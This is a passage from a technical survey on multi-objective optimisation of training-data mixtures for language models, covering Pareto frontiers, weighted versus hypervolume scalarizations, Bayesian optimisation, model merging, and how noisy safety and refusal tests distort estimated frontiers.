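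The exponent of the overfitting term rose with model size, from 1.21 at 64 million parameters to 2.41 at 102 million and 3.43 at 317 million. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to end up with a dominated mixture when a small direction's share increases. Their coefficients only partly support this. With 260,000 examples, the best share rises to about 0.46 for the medium model and 0.52 for the large one, so fewer shares are dominated. But overshooting does raise the loss more in larger models, with an increase from the best share to 0.9 adding 0.42 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest.

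### Why a sweep is not a frontier

Chen and colleagues report what they call "the collapse of Pareto front". By the usual definition, the frontier still exists but covers less of the sweep, which is the set of outcomes from varying a share. The sweep and the frontier are the same only if every change of share improves one objective and worsens another, as in the toy example.

Pretraining may be less prone to this failure. In the two-direction experiments, the 64-million-parameter translation models trained on up to two billion tokens. If examples average 30 tokens, a share of 0.34 means training repeats each of the 260,000 examples almost 90 times. The limit of four passes in *Olmix* would rule out such a mixture. The failure is more likely with small fine-tuning datasets, such as a few thousand written refusals.

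Overfitting is not the only cause. After DPO in the 4chan experiment, the 20% mixture was worse than the 15% mixture on both toxicity tests and on loss, even though forum text was not scarce. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) varied the weight of safety data from 0 to 1 in five steps, with the same number of training steps each time. Moderate weights improved safety while preserving medical capability, while larger weights improved safety at the expense of capability. If capability at a moderate weight is at least as high as with no safety data, the mixture without safety data is dominated, which puts the dominated part at the low end of this sweep.

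Even the undominated mixtures in a sweep may not be on the full frontier, because a mixture with different proportions of the other domains may dominate them.

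## Finding the frontier: weighted sums, limits and direct search

With a surrogate for each objective, a developer can generate random mixtures and discard the dominated ones. This works well for two or three domains, but with 24 domains very few random mixtures land near the frontier. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues got poor results from random search even when they only wanted one good mixture. It is usually better to aim at the frontier deliberately, and there are four common ways to do so:

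- Weighted sums: minimize a weighted sum of the objectives, then repeat with other preference weights.
- Tchebycheff scalarization (also spelled Chebyshev): minimize maxᵢ λᵢ(fᵢ − zᵢ), where fᵢ is objective i, λᵢ is its preference weight, and zᵢ is the lowest value that objective can reach on its own. The point z is called the ideal point. DoReMi's worst-case score has the same form.
- Limits: minimize one objective while keeping each of the others below a ceiling, then repeat with other ceilings.
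- Direct search: look for mixtures that improve the whole set of outcomes found so far, for example by increasing its hypervolume.

### Three mixtures

Suppose three mixtures have the loss pairs A (1, 5), B (3.5, 3.5) and C (5, 1). None of them dominates another. The table shows how each procedure scores them, using a reference point of (6, 6) for the hypervolume.

| Procedure | A | B | C | Selected |
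|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | A or C |
| Tchebycheff from (1, 1), both weights 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | B |
| Lowest first loss, with second loss at most 4 | not allowed | 3.5 | 5 | B |
| Hypervolume added to a set containing A and C | 0 | 2.25 | 0 | B |

Changing the weights doesn't make the weighted sum select B. If the first loss has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, then A scores 5 − 4w, C scores 1 + 4w, and B always scores 3.5. B beats A only if w is below 0.375 and beats C only if w is above 0.625, so it can never beat both. This happens because B lies in an inward dent in the frontier, where the midpoint between A and C, (3, 3), is better than B on both losses.

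Tchebycheff scalarization and limits can both rank a dominated mixture equal to the one that dominates it. A fourth mixture with losses (3.5, 2) would dominate B but get the same Tchebycheff score of 2.5. It would also tie with B under the limit in the table. Adding a very small multiple of the plain sum of the losses to the score breaks such ties in favor of the dominating mixture.

Limits are often the easiest method to explain, because a developer may already have a ceiling in mind. They become awkward with many objectives. Trying ten ceilings for each of three safety measures means solving 1,000 problems, and some combinations of ceilings will be impossible to meet.

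### When weighted sums are enough

A function is convex if its value at any blend of two points is at most the same blend of its values at those points. If every objective is convex in the mixture, the frontier has no inward dents, and weighted sums can reach all of it. The proof has three steps.

1. Take any two allowed mixtures, x and y, and blend them in proportions t and 1 − t. The result is also an allowed mixture, because the simplex and the limits on repeated data contain every blend of their members.
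2. By convexity, each objective satisfies fᵢ(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t fᵢ(x) + (1 − t) fᵢ(y). The blend is therefore at least as good as the corresponding point on the straight line between the two outcomes. This means that the set of all outcomes that some mixture matches or beats is convex.
3. Every frontier point is on the boundary of this set. At any boundary point of a convex set, we can draw a line (or a plane, with more objectives) that touches the set there and has the whole set on one side. The direction perpendicular to this line gives the preference weights. None of them is negative, because the set includes arbitrarily bad outcomes. The frontier point minimizes the weighted sum with these weights.

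If the objectives in the example with A, B and C were convex, an equal blend of the mixtures behind A and C would have losses of at most (3, 3). B would then be on the frontier only because nobody had tried that blend.

The data mixing law L = c + k exp(t₁r₁ + … + tₘrₘ) is convex whenever k is positive. For any blend of two mixtures, the exponent is a weighted average of their exponents, and the exponential of a weighted average is never more than the same weighted average of the exponentials. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so the average of many such laws is convex too. This let Chen and colleagues use an exact solver in *Olmix*.

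MixMin's loss, the average of −ln(r₁p₁ + … + rₘpₘ) over the target text, is also convex, because the sum inside the logarithm is linear in the shares and −ln is convex. A developer could therefore map the predicted frontier between loss on mathematics and loss on written refusals by changing the preference weights, without training more models. Real models differ from the ideal ones that MixMin assumes, but Thudi and colleagues show that if every trained model is within a distance ε of the ideal one, the chosen mixture's loss is at most 2Cε above the best possible. Here C measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the predictions.

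| Surrogate | Convex in the mixture? |
|---|---|
| Data mixing law with positive k | Yes |
| MixMin | Yes |
| BiMix power law | Yes |
| Linear regression | Yes, but a weighted sum usually selects a corner |
| Scheffé model with interactions | Not always; positive interactions can break it |
| Boosted trees | No |
| Gaussian process | Not guaranteed |

Weighted sums can be an impractical way to find a point on the frontier even when some weights make that point optimal. For example, if two linear regression surrogates give a straight frontier, one pair of weights scores every point on it equally, and any other pair selects an end. A sweep over the weights would therefore return only the two ends.

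### Spacing the weights

In the toy example from the introduction, suppose the developer minimizes L + wT, where w is the weight on toxicity. Setting the slope to zero gives

−1.6 exp(−8x) + 0.3w exp(6x) = 0, so x = ln(5.333/w)/14

| Weight w | Forum share x | Capability loss | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.235 | 2.531 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.120 | 2.577 | 0.152 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 2.644 | 0.114 |

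Any weight above 5.33 selects a forum share of zero, and any weight below 0.08 selects the maximum of 0.3. Between these, the share depends on the logarithm of the weight, so evenly spaced weights cover the frontier unevenly. Weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 all give shares between 0 and 0.12, which leaves the upper 60% of the range uncovered. Multiplying the weight by a constant each time works better, since every doubling lowers the share by about 0.05. A developer who doesn't know the curve can add weights wherever neighbouring solutions are far apart.

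This may partly explain an otherwise surprising result in *Optimal Scalarizations for Sublinear Hypervolume Regret* (Zhang, 2023). Weighted sums with random weights covered known three-objective frontiers more slowly than non-linear scalarizations did, even when the frontier was convex.

Evenly spaced toxicity limits avoid this problem because they produce evenly spaced toxicity values. If the objectives are convex, each limit also corresponds to a weight. In the toy example, a limit of 0.15 selects the same mixture as a weight of 1.06.

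If one data mixing law predicts each objective, limits are also very easy to compute. Toxicity of at most τ means c + k exp(t₁r₁ + … + tₘrₘ) ≤ τ, which we can rewrite as

t₁r₁ + … + tₘrₘ ≤ ln((τ − c)/k)

This is linear in the shares. Minimizing predicted loss also means minimizing a weighted sum of the shares, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves almost instantly. With one toxicity limit, there is always a best mixture in which at most two domains have shares strictly between zero and their maximum. Developers should be suspicious of such extreme mixtures, because small errors in the coefficients can move a domain's share from zero to its maximum. Averaging separate laws for many tasks, as *Olmix* does, makes less extreme mixtures possible.

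### How safety scores create dents

The convexity argument requires the scores that the developer optimizes to be convex, but safety scores often level off. If a toxicity rate rises quickly and then flattens, the data mixing law fitted to it has a negative k, which makes it concave. Deliberately raising the loss on dangerous text causes the same problem, as it did for MixMin.

Here is another invented example using the toy capability loss. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−x) on each attempt, and attempts are independent. The probability S that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − exp(−nx). Substituting this into the formula for capability loss gives the frontier

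L = 2.50 + 0.20(1 − S)^(8/n)

With one attempt, the exponent is 8 and the frontier is convex, so weighted sums reach every point. With 20 attempts, the exponent is 0.4 and the frontier is concave along its whole length, so weighted sums find only two mixtures. A weight on S below 0.18 selects x = 0.3, and a larger weight selects x = 0. The models are the same in both cases, and so are the mixtures on the frontier, because S increases with x however many attempts the attacker makes. The number of attempts affects only which of these mixtures a weighted sum can find. With 20 attempts, a ceiling of 0.5 on S would still find x = 0.035.

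Thresholds have a similar effect. Suppose the developer replaces toxicity with a grade of 0 for toxicity up to 0.12, 1 for up to 0.13, and 2 for anything higher. The lowest toy losses at these grades are 2.628, 2.607 and 2.518. The first and last average 2.573, which is lower than the loss at the middle grade, so no weighted sum selects the middle grade.

A finite list of trained models can have dents even if the full frontier has none. *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (Hsiao, Xu and colleagues, 2011) proves that, for large numbers of points scattered at random in a square, weighted sums find on average between half and five sixths of the undominated ones. In simulations, the fraction was about 0.7.

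The eight mixtures from the previous section, which Belenki and colleagues tested, fit this pattern. Six were undominated, but weighted sums of the two measured perplexities can select only four of them. They miss DoReMi's mixture and the one chosen for both objectives. The latter has a task-text perplexity of 20.59 at a training-domain perplexity of 9.26, where the straight line between its neighbours on the frontier is lower, at 20.46. So once the models have been trained and measured, checking dominance directly is better than sweeping weights over the results.

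### Random non-linear scalarizations

These failures are a case against weighted sums, but not against scalarization in general. Zhang argues that people have dismissed scalarization too quickly because of its linear form. Suppose we choose a reference point and let gᵢ be the amount by which a mixture beats it on objective i. The hypervolume scalarization for k objectives is

s(g) = minᵢ (gᵢ/λᵢ)ᵏ

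where λ is a direction of length one with positive components. Geometrically, we draw a ray from the reference point in the direction λ and measure how far it goes before it leaves the region that the mixture dominates. The best mixture for that direction is the one whose region extends furthest along the ray.

In the example with A, B and C and a reference point of (6, 6), B beats the reference point by 2.5 on each loss, while A beats it by 5 on one loss and 1 on the other. B has the best score for every ray between 21.8° and 68.2°. A direction drawn uniformly at random therefore selects B about 52% of the time, although no weighted sum selects it.

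*Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* proves that averaging the best score over random directions gives the set's hypervolume, up to a constant factor (π/4 for two objectives). This is how areas are usually found in polar coordinates. If the developer keeps drawing directions and solving each problem well, the solutions converge to the whole frontier, including its dents. The proof covers Bayesian optimization, and a version of it covers any single-objective optimizer with a convergence guarantee. *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (2024) describes a Google optimizer that uses these scalarizations.

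Convergence may be slow if there are many objectives. Zhang proves that after T draws the missing hypervolume is at most a constant times T^(−1/k). Halving this bound takes four times as many draws with two objectives and 32 times as many with five. The result assumes that each problem is solved exactly, which is realistic for a fitted surrogate but not when every evaluation is a training run.

According to Zhang, hypervolume and Tchebycheff scalarizations are equivalent for two objectives. A developer with one capability measure and one safety measure can therefore use whichever is more convenient, as long as the directions or weights vary enough.

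### Direct search

Direct search scores a candidate by what it would add to the current set. The best-known score is expected hypervolume improvement (EHVI):

EHVI(x) = E[HV(P ∪ {f(x)}) − HV(P)]

Here P is the set of outcomes measured so far, HV is its hypervolume, and the expectation is over the surrogate's uncertainty about f(x). Suppose the developer has measured A and C, and the surrogate predicts that an untried mixture is equally likely to give (3.5, 3.5) or (5.5, 5.5). The first outcome would add 2.25 to the hypervolume, and the second would add nothing because A dominates it. The EHVI is therefore 1.125.

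Evolutionary algorithms, such as NSGA-II, keep a population of candidates instead. In each generation, NSGA-II creates new candidates by combining and altering old ones, then keeps those that the fewest others dominate, preferring candidates in sparsely covered parts of the frontier. This usually takes many evaluations, so it suits problems where each evaluation takes little compute. *Model Merging* (2026), for example, uses NSGA-II to search for ways of combining trained models, and reduces the work by testing the merged models on a small part of each benchmark and estimating the full score. MOSAIC's agent-led search was also loosely a form of direct search.

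Tests with few evaluations come mostly from other fields. *Bayesian Optimization for Molecules Should Be Pareto-Aware* (Yong, Hosseini-Gerami and colleagues, 2025) compared EHVI with a fixed weighted sum on three drug design tasks. Each task had three objectives, such as similarity to a known drug. Both methods used the same surrogates and could evaluate 200 of 10,000 molecules. EHVI reached a higher hypervolume on two tasks. On the third, both methods reached a similar hypervolume, but EHVI got there sooner.

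The standardized differences in hypervolume ranged from 0.58 to 1.09, which is medium to large, but each method had only three runs per task. The comparison also favours EHVI because hypervolume measures coverage of the whole frontier, while a single set of weights is used to search for one point on it. Yong and colleagues chose this baseline because it is common in practice, and they acknowledge that random or adaptive weights might do better.

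*Top-k Pareto Bandits* (2026) includes stronger alternatives, but its test problems are simulated. The task is to repeatedly choose a small set of options whose rewards are unknown and noisy. Choosing the set directly by hypervolume beat every scalarization method on linear, convex, concave and clustered frontiers, with two to five objectives. On linear frontiers, its lead over the closest alternative grew from 27% with two objectives to 79% with five.

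However, Zhang found that on standard two-objective test functions, EHVI concentrated too much on the middle of the frontier, while random hypervolume scalarizations explored the ends more. For data mixtures, the ends include the safest mixture and the most capable one, so a developer using EHVI should train models near both ends before the search. In *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations*, the advantage of hypervolume scalarizations over other scalarizations was also smaller when the frontier was even partly convex. So direct search is clearly better than one fixed weighted sum for finding a frontier, but its advantage over well-chosen random scalarizations is less certain.

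### Bayesian optimization of mixtures

The plans in the earlier section on training runs fix all or most of the mixtures in advance. Bayesian optimization instead uses each result to choose the next mixture. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to pretraining and fine-tuning.

Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives every untried mixture a predicted score and a standard deviation. It assumes that similar mixtures have similar scores. For mixtures π and π′, the assumed correlation is

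exp(−‖π − π′‖² / 2σ²)

where σ, estimated from the data, controls how quickly the correlation falls with distance. The standard deviation is small near mixtures that the developer has already tried and larger elsewhere. *MixAtlas* (2026), which uses the same kind of surrogate for models that handle both text and images, treats high uncertainty as a sign that another proxy run there would be informative.

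The next mixture is the one with the highest expected improvement, the average of max(0, y − y*), where y is the uncertain new score and y* is the best score so far. Suppose the best score is 0.590, mixture P has a predicted score of 0.591 with a standard deviation of 0.001, and mixture Q has a predicted score of 0.588 with a standard deviation of 0.006. The expected improvement is 0.0011 for P and 0.0015 for Q. The developer would therefore try Q next, because although Q will probably score below the current best, it is more likely than P to beat that score by a wide margin.

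A second version also chooses the size of the next model. It estimates how much each run would reduce uncertainty about the best achievable score, then divides this estimate by the run's cost. It chose almost only small models at first, then a mix of sizes, and finally large ones.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on already completed runs, so "training" a model meant looking up its result. For the Pile, the version with several sizes found the best mixture for a one-billion-parameter model using 7.7 units of compute, counted in proportion to model size. The one-size version needed 24 units, and the other methods needed at least 45. For fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model, the version with several sizes was 4.4 times as fast as the other methods.

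The advantage in a real search is probably smaller than these figures. The "best mixture" was the best of only 48 mixtures for the Pile and 60 for fine-tuning. The comparison with RegMix also used its linear regression on randomly ordered runs, not its boosted trees. A sequential search also takes longer than a parallel one with the same compute, because each run has to wait for the previous result, whereas a developer can train 75 planned proxies at the same time.

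ADMIRE-BayesOpt optimizes the unweighted average of all test scores, which can hide a poor score on one test. Chen and colleagues found that among the seven-billion-parameter models, the mixture with the best average was near the bottom on HumanEval, a coding test. They suggest that researchers who care about particular evaluations, such as safety, may need something more robust than the average. They also released 460 fine-tuning runs with results on 17 benchmarks, so anyone can check, without training a model, which of those mixtures are undominated on a chosen pair of tests.

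*DUET* uses Bayesian optimization when the developer can't see the target task and has only noisy feedback, such as users' ratings of a chatbot. This could help with safety problems that appear only in deployment, but each round of feedback would then come from real users.

### Extending the search to several objectives

The usual extension fits a separate Gaussian process to each objective. The developer then needs a rule for choosing the next mixture, and there are several:

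- Draw a random scalarization at every step, apply it to the optimistic estimates for all objectives, and train on the mixture with the best result. *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations* uses this rule.
- Choose the mixture with the highest EHVI.
- Compute a single-objective score, such as expected improvement, for each objective separately. Find the mixtures that are undominated on these scores, then rank them by the hypervolume that their predicted outcomes would add. *Simple Extensions of Single-Objective Acquisition Functions and Hedge Strategies* (2026) proposes this.

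Noise is a particular problem for EHVI because a proxy that gets a low toxicity score by luck appears to dominate a large region, and the search then avoids mixtures that are really better. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) introduced a version called qNEHVI, which averages over plausible true values for the earlier runs instead of treating their measurements as exact. qNEHVI also proposes several mixtures at once, so the developer can train proxies on them in parallel.

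### Mixture-Trained Merging

Kim and colleagues use qNEHVI in Mixture-Trained Merging (MTM), which combines a search over mixtures with the construction of the final model. Their main experiment fine-tunes a model for three objectives: mathematics, code and following instructions. They train one copy of the model, called a branch, for each objective, then merge the branches by averaging their parameter changes:

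θ = θ₀ + α₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + α₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + α₃(θ₃ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ denotes the parameters of the shared starting model, θₖ denotes those of branch k, and the merge weights αₖ sum to one. MTM uses MergeMix's approximation from the previous section, in which merging the branches with weights α is a proxy for training on a mixture with shares α.

The approximation fails when the branches' parameters differ too much. When Kim and colleagues merged a branch trained only on mathematics with one trained only on code, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from about 85% to below 50% as the weight on the code branch increased. Branches trained on 70% of one subject and 30% of the other did well on both subjects over a wide range of merge weights. MTM therefore trains each branch on a mixture that favours one objective but includes the others.

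Each round has four steps:

1. Train the branches from the current shared model. In the first round, each branch sees only its own domain.
2. Test an initial set of merges, including each branch alone and the equal merge. Then let qNEHVI propose further merge weights that are likely to increase the hypervolume, and test those too.
3. Select the merge with the highest average score. It becomes the shared model for the next round, or the final model if this is the last round.
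4. For each objective, find the merge that scores highest on it without letting any other objective fall below a limit, such as the previous shared model's score. Use this merge to set the branch's next training mixture.

For example, with only mathematics and code, the first round might select merge weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the mathematics branch, and 0.3 and 0.7 for the code branch. The mathematics branch would then train on 80% mathematics, and the code branch on 30% mathematics. If the second round selected weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for the mathematics branch, its next mixture would contain 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75% mathematics.

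MTM combines hypervolume search, limits and an equally weighted sum. It uses the weighted sum to select the final merge, so it can't select an undominated merge in a dent in the frontier, even if qNEHVI has found one. A developer could save the other undominated merges, since step 2 has already tested them.

MTM had the highest average among the merging methods on both Qwen3-4B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. To test whether the branch mixtures and merge weights from Qwen3-4B transfer, Kim and colleagues reused them on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and compared the result with two simple baselines.

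| Method | MATH-500 | MBPP+ (code) | IFEval (instructions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge | 37.00 | 27.78 | 37.65 | 34.14 |
| Equal mixture | 32.40 | 24.07 | 43.63 | 33.37 |
| MTM recipe | 32.00 | 34.66 | 45.93 | 37.53 |

The MTM recipe has the best average, but none of the three models dominates another. The evidence for placing the equal mixture on the frontier is weak, because it depends on a lead over the MTM recipe of 0.4 points in mathematics, or two problems out of 500. The equal merge has a more substantial lead of five points in mathematics, so someone who mainly needed mathematics might prefer that model.

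None of these objectives measures safety, and Kim and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. Later preference training could change which merges are on the frontier, as DPO did for mixtures in the 4chan experiment.

### MergeMix and DeMix

After its search, MergeMix trains a new model on the chosen mixture, while MTM keeps the merged model. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, MergeMix took twice the training of the original branches, and MTM took 0.70 to 0.75 times as much. But training the new model lets the developer measure the chosen mixture's effect directly.

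*Decouple Searching from Training* applies the same idea to pretraining, with a method called DeMix. It trained seven models from a shared starting point, each on 30 billion tokens, half from one dataset and half from general text. It then compared merged models with 96 models trained on real mixtures. The rank correlation between the two, averaged over general language understanding, code and mathematics, was 0.81. Ordinary proxies reached 0.53 with about the same total training, and needed over six times as much to reach 0.82.

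The average hides large differences between capabilities among the best mixtures. In the top quarter, the rank correlation was 0.97 for mathematics and 0.80 for code, but zero for general language understanding. On that measure, merged models' scores could be used to separate good mixtures from bad ones, but not to rank the good ones. A frontier that included general language understanding would be unreliable among the good mixtures, which are the ones a developer needs to choose between.

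### Which procedure to use

The best procedure depends mainly on how much compute one evaluation takes. A prediction from a fitted surrogate takes almost none. Testing one merged model in DeMix took 0.3 GPU-hours, while training one ordinary proxy on two billion tokens took 46.

A dense search is easy when the surrogate takes little compute to evaluate. For a few domains, the developer can evaluate a fine grid and discard the dominated mixtures. For many domains, it is better to solve for the lowest predicted loss under each of many toxicity limits. Weighted sums work equally well if every surrogate is convex and the weights are spaced carefully. EHVI is designed to save evaluations, so there is little reason to use it here.

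Direct search matters most when each evaluation requires a training run, especially if the developer can do only a few dozen runs and has no trustworthy surrogate. qNEHVI is a reasonable choice because it handles noisy safety scores and can propose a batch of runs at once. Merged models are an intermediate case, since a developer can test a few hundred but not a million, and so still needs to choose them carefully. If the developer has already settled on a toxicity ceiling, the simplest approach is to optimize capability under that ceiling, then solve again with slightly higher and lower ceilings to see how much capability changes.

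## Checking an estimated frontier

Errors in fitted predictions and noise in measured results both make an estimated frontier look too good. Noise can also put dominated mixtures on the frontier.

### How luck gets onto the frontier

Suppose a developer trains 20 proxies on the same mixture by mistake and plots them as 20 different mixtures. Their true loss and toxicity are identical, but the measurements differ by chance. If we sort the runs by measured loss, lowest first, the kth run is undominated only if it has the lowest toxicity of the first k. When the noise in the two measures is independent, this has probability 1/k. The expected number of runs on the measured frontier is therefore

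1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6

These three or four runs look like a trade-off, even though none exists. They also look better than they are. The lowest of 20 normally distributed measurements is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the true value. If the noise in loss has a standard deviation of 0.01, the low-loss end of the frontier is on average 0.019 too low. With 100 runs it would be 0.025 too low, so the error grows with the number of runs.

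Real mixtures often differ by less than the measurement noise. In the toy example, the mixture with 10% forum text (loss 2.590, toxicity 0.141) dominates the one with garbled web pages (2.60 and 0.15). If every measurement of loss or toxicity has a standard deviation of 0.01 and each mixture is run once, the garbled mixture looks better on loss 24% of the time and on toxicity 26% of the time.

| Runs averaged per mixture | Garbled mixture looks undominated | Better mixture looks dominated |
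|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 6% |
| 4 | 17% | 1% |
| 16 | 1% | under 0.1% |

The first error is much more common because a mixture can escape dominance through good luck on one objective, whereas the second error requires the comparison to be wrong on both.

*Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) calls these errors inclusion and exclusion, and adds a third. Someone who chooses from the frontier by measured values may choose the wrong solution, even if the frontier contains the right ones. Branke added noise to a set of solutions and selected the one with the best measured score for each of many preference weights. As the noise level rose from 0.01 to 0.2, the average measured score of the selected solutions improved from 12.7 to 7.1 (lower is better), but their average true score worsened from 13.0 to 13.4.

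*Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the optimizer's curse as the disappointment to expect after choosing the best of several noisy estimates. In a frontier search, it shows up as a gap between the results used for the search and results on new data. In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) measured this gap while tuning a classifier for precision and recall on a credit dataset. Increasing the configurations from 200 to 500 raised the hypervolume from 0.643 to 0.656 on the validation data, which they used for selection.

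On separate test data, some of the selected configurations dominated others. Feurer and colleagues therefore computed an optimistic hypervolume, which assumes that the user picks well among them, and a pessimistic one, which assumes that the user picks badly. With a longer search, the optimistic value rose from 0.627 to 0.638, but the pessimistic one fell from 0.606 to 0.572. For a second classifier, both fell while the validation hypervolume rose slightly. These results come from only one dataset, but we would expect them if the longer search was partly finding configurations that scored well on the validation data by chance.

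### Fresh tests and repeated seeds

The easiest remedy is to test the selected models again on new prompts and replace the old scores with the new ones. Averaging the two would keep half of the bias, because the developer selected the models partly for old scores that were good by chance. Retesting mixtures that narrowly missed the frontier also helps, since some of them may have scored poorly by chance.

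Luck in training, such as a favourable random initialization or document order, can still affect a model's scores. If the developer plans to release the tested model, that luck is a real advantage. With a proxy, only the mixture carries over to the full-size model, so the developer has to retrain the proxy with other random seeds. Scores can differ widely between runs. In MOSAIC, three rounds with the same dataset shares had safety scores from 3.97 to 4.67, although the mix within each dataset also changed.

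A frontier can look reasonable but disappear when researchers evaluate the same solutions again. *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) reports this happening in simulated laser experiments with a high noise level.

A developer who can't train with many seeds can estimate the noise from the last few checkpoints of a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten one-billion-parameter models that differed only in initialization and ten that differed only in data order. Across benchmarks, both kinds of variation correlated closely with how much the score fluctuated between the last few checkpoints of one run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). On one set of science questions, accuracy varied by 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints. Averaging scores over several checkpoints reduced the noise and made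 predictions from small models more reliable. Their benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics and code, so a developer should check the relationship on a few seeds before relying on it for toxicity or refusal.

A surrogate also averages out some noise, because it combines results from many mixtures. The developer can select the frontier from the surrogate's predictions instead of the raw measurements, an option that *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* discusses. The estimated frontier then depends on how well the surrogate fits.

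### The probability that a mixture is undominated

A plot of the frontier puts each mixture either on it or off it. We can instead estimate how likely each mixture is to be undominated:

1. Draw a plausible true value for every objective of every mixture.
2. Find the undominated mixtures in this draw.
3. Repeat many times, and record how often each mixture is undominated.

*Bayesian multi-objective optimization for stochastic simulators* (2022) does this with 40 draws from a Gaussian process and plots the probabilities as a heat map. With 40 draws, a probability near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so thousands of draws are worth using when sampling from the fitted surrogate takes little compute. *Random Pareto front surfaces* (2024) also treats the whole frontier as random, so it can show uncertainty about where the frontier lies as well as which points belong to it.

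Without a surrogate, the developer can use the bootstrap, resampling the test prompts with replacement and recomputing the frontier each time. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) uses this method to construct confidence intervals for a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. If all the models answered the same prompts, each resample should use the same prompts for every model, because some prompts are hard for all of them. To account for randomness in training, the developer must also resample over seeds.

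The bootstrap shows how unstable the frontier is, but it doesn't remove the optimism. Resampling adds noise to measurements that are already noisy, so on average the resampled frontiers look even better than the measured one. The bootstrap also fails on small tests with extreme scores. If a model refuses all 16 harmful prompts, every resample contains 16 refusals and the estimated uncertainty is zero.

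*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows in simulations that both the bootstrap and the usual normal approximation give unreliable intervals on small tests. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For S successes in N questions, the Bayesian method with a uniform prior draws the true rate from a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. We can also use this method for the first step above.

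### A safety test with 16 prompts

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* shows how much these problems matter in practice. It reports a composition scan for a Brazilian Portuguese model meant to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. One model per mixture was fine-tuned on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers and general instruction data, which made up 10% to 60% of the mix in steps of ten points. Each model was tested on 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts.

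| General data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 | dominated |
| 30% | 16 of 16 | 5 of 34 | on frontier |
| 40% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 | on frontier |
| 50% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 | on frontier |
| 60% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 | dominated |

(The developers don't give the over-refusal rate at 30% directly, but it follows from their combined score. The 20% mixture also refused all 16 harmful prompts, with over-refusal between its neighbours'.)

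Changing one answer moves the safety score by 6.25 percentage points. If the model with 60% general data had refused one more harmful prompt, it would have dominated the 30% mixture, and the frontier would have run from 40% to 60% general data instead of 30% to 50%.

The Wilson interval for a measured rate p on n prompts is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 15 refusals out of 16, it runs from 71.7% to 98.9%. The normal approximation would give 81.9% to 105.6%, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval for 16 out of 16 is 80.6% to 100%, and for 14 out of 16 it is 64.0% to 96.5%, so all three overlap heavily.

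The drop in over-refusal is better supported than the drop in safety. The number of harmless prompts refused fell from 11 with the 10% mixture to 2 with the 50% mixture. If both models were given the same prompts, an exact paired test gives a p-value between 0.004 and 0.022, depending on how many prompts both models refused. The p-value for the drop in safety from 16 to 14 is 0.5. The rise in over-refusal from 2 to 4 between the 50% and 60% mixtures could also easily be due to chance.

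The table indicates that the 40% mixture dominates the 60% one, but this is uncertain. They tie on safety, so under the Beta distributions each is equally likely to be safer. The 40% mixture has a 65% chance of having the lower over-refusal rate. If the errors are independent, the probability that it is better on both is only 0.5 × 0.65, or about 32%. This estimate doesn't include differences between training runs, which the scan can't measure because it used one seed.

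For these reasons, the developers treat their preferred range of 40% to 50% as exploratory. They also say that this range "dominates the extremes on both axes", but by the usual definition it doesn't dominate the 10% mixture, which refused more harmful prompts. The scan also varied the amount of training, because the developers held the other examples fixed and so more than doubled the total number of examples between the 10% and 60% mixtures.

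The recommended follow-up uses 150 to 300 prompts per category. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true refusal rates of 93.75% and 87.5%, a developer would need about 340 prompts per mixture if each mixture gets different prompts, and probably fewer if all the models answer the same ones.

The developers tested their final model, trained on a mix with 48% general data, on 218 harmful prompts. Their automatic scorer counted 97.2% of the answers as refusals, with a Wilson interval of 94.1% to 98.7%. The developers read the other six answers and found that four were refusals in unexpected wording. One such scoring error in the 16-prompt scan could have changed the frontier, so it is worth reading every apparent failure when there are so few.

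### Whether the frontier holds for larger models

More prompts and seeds make the proxy results more precise, but they can't show whether a larger model has the same frontier. Yang, Liu and Li (2026) ran the same set of mixtures on two models in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*. They trained with DPO on 500 preference pairs about helpfulness, 500 about harmlessness, and a varying number that favoured withholding an invented private identifier. The privacy pairs made up 0% to 52% of the pool.

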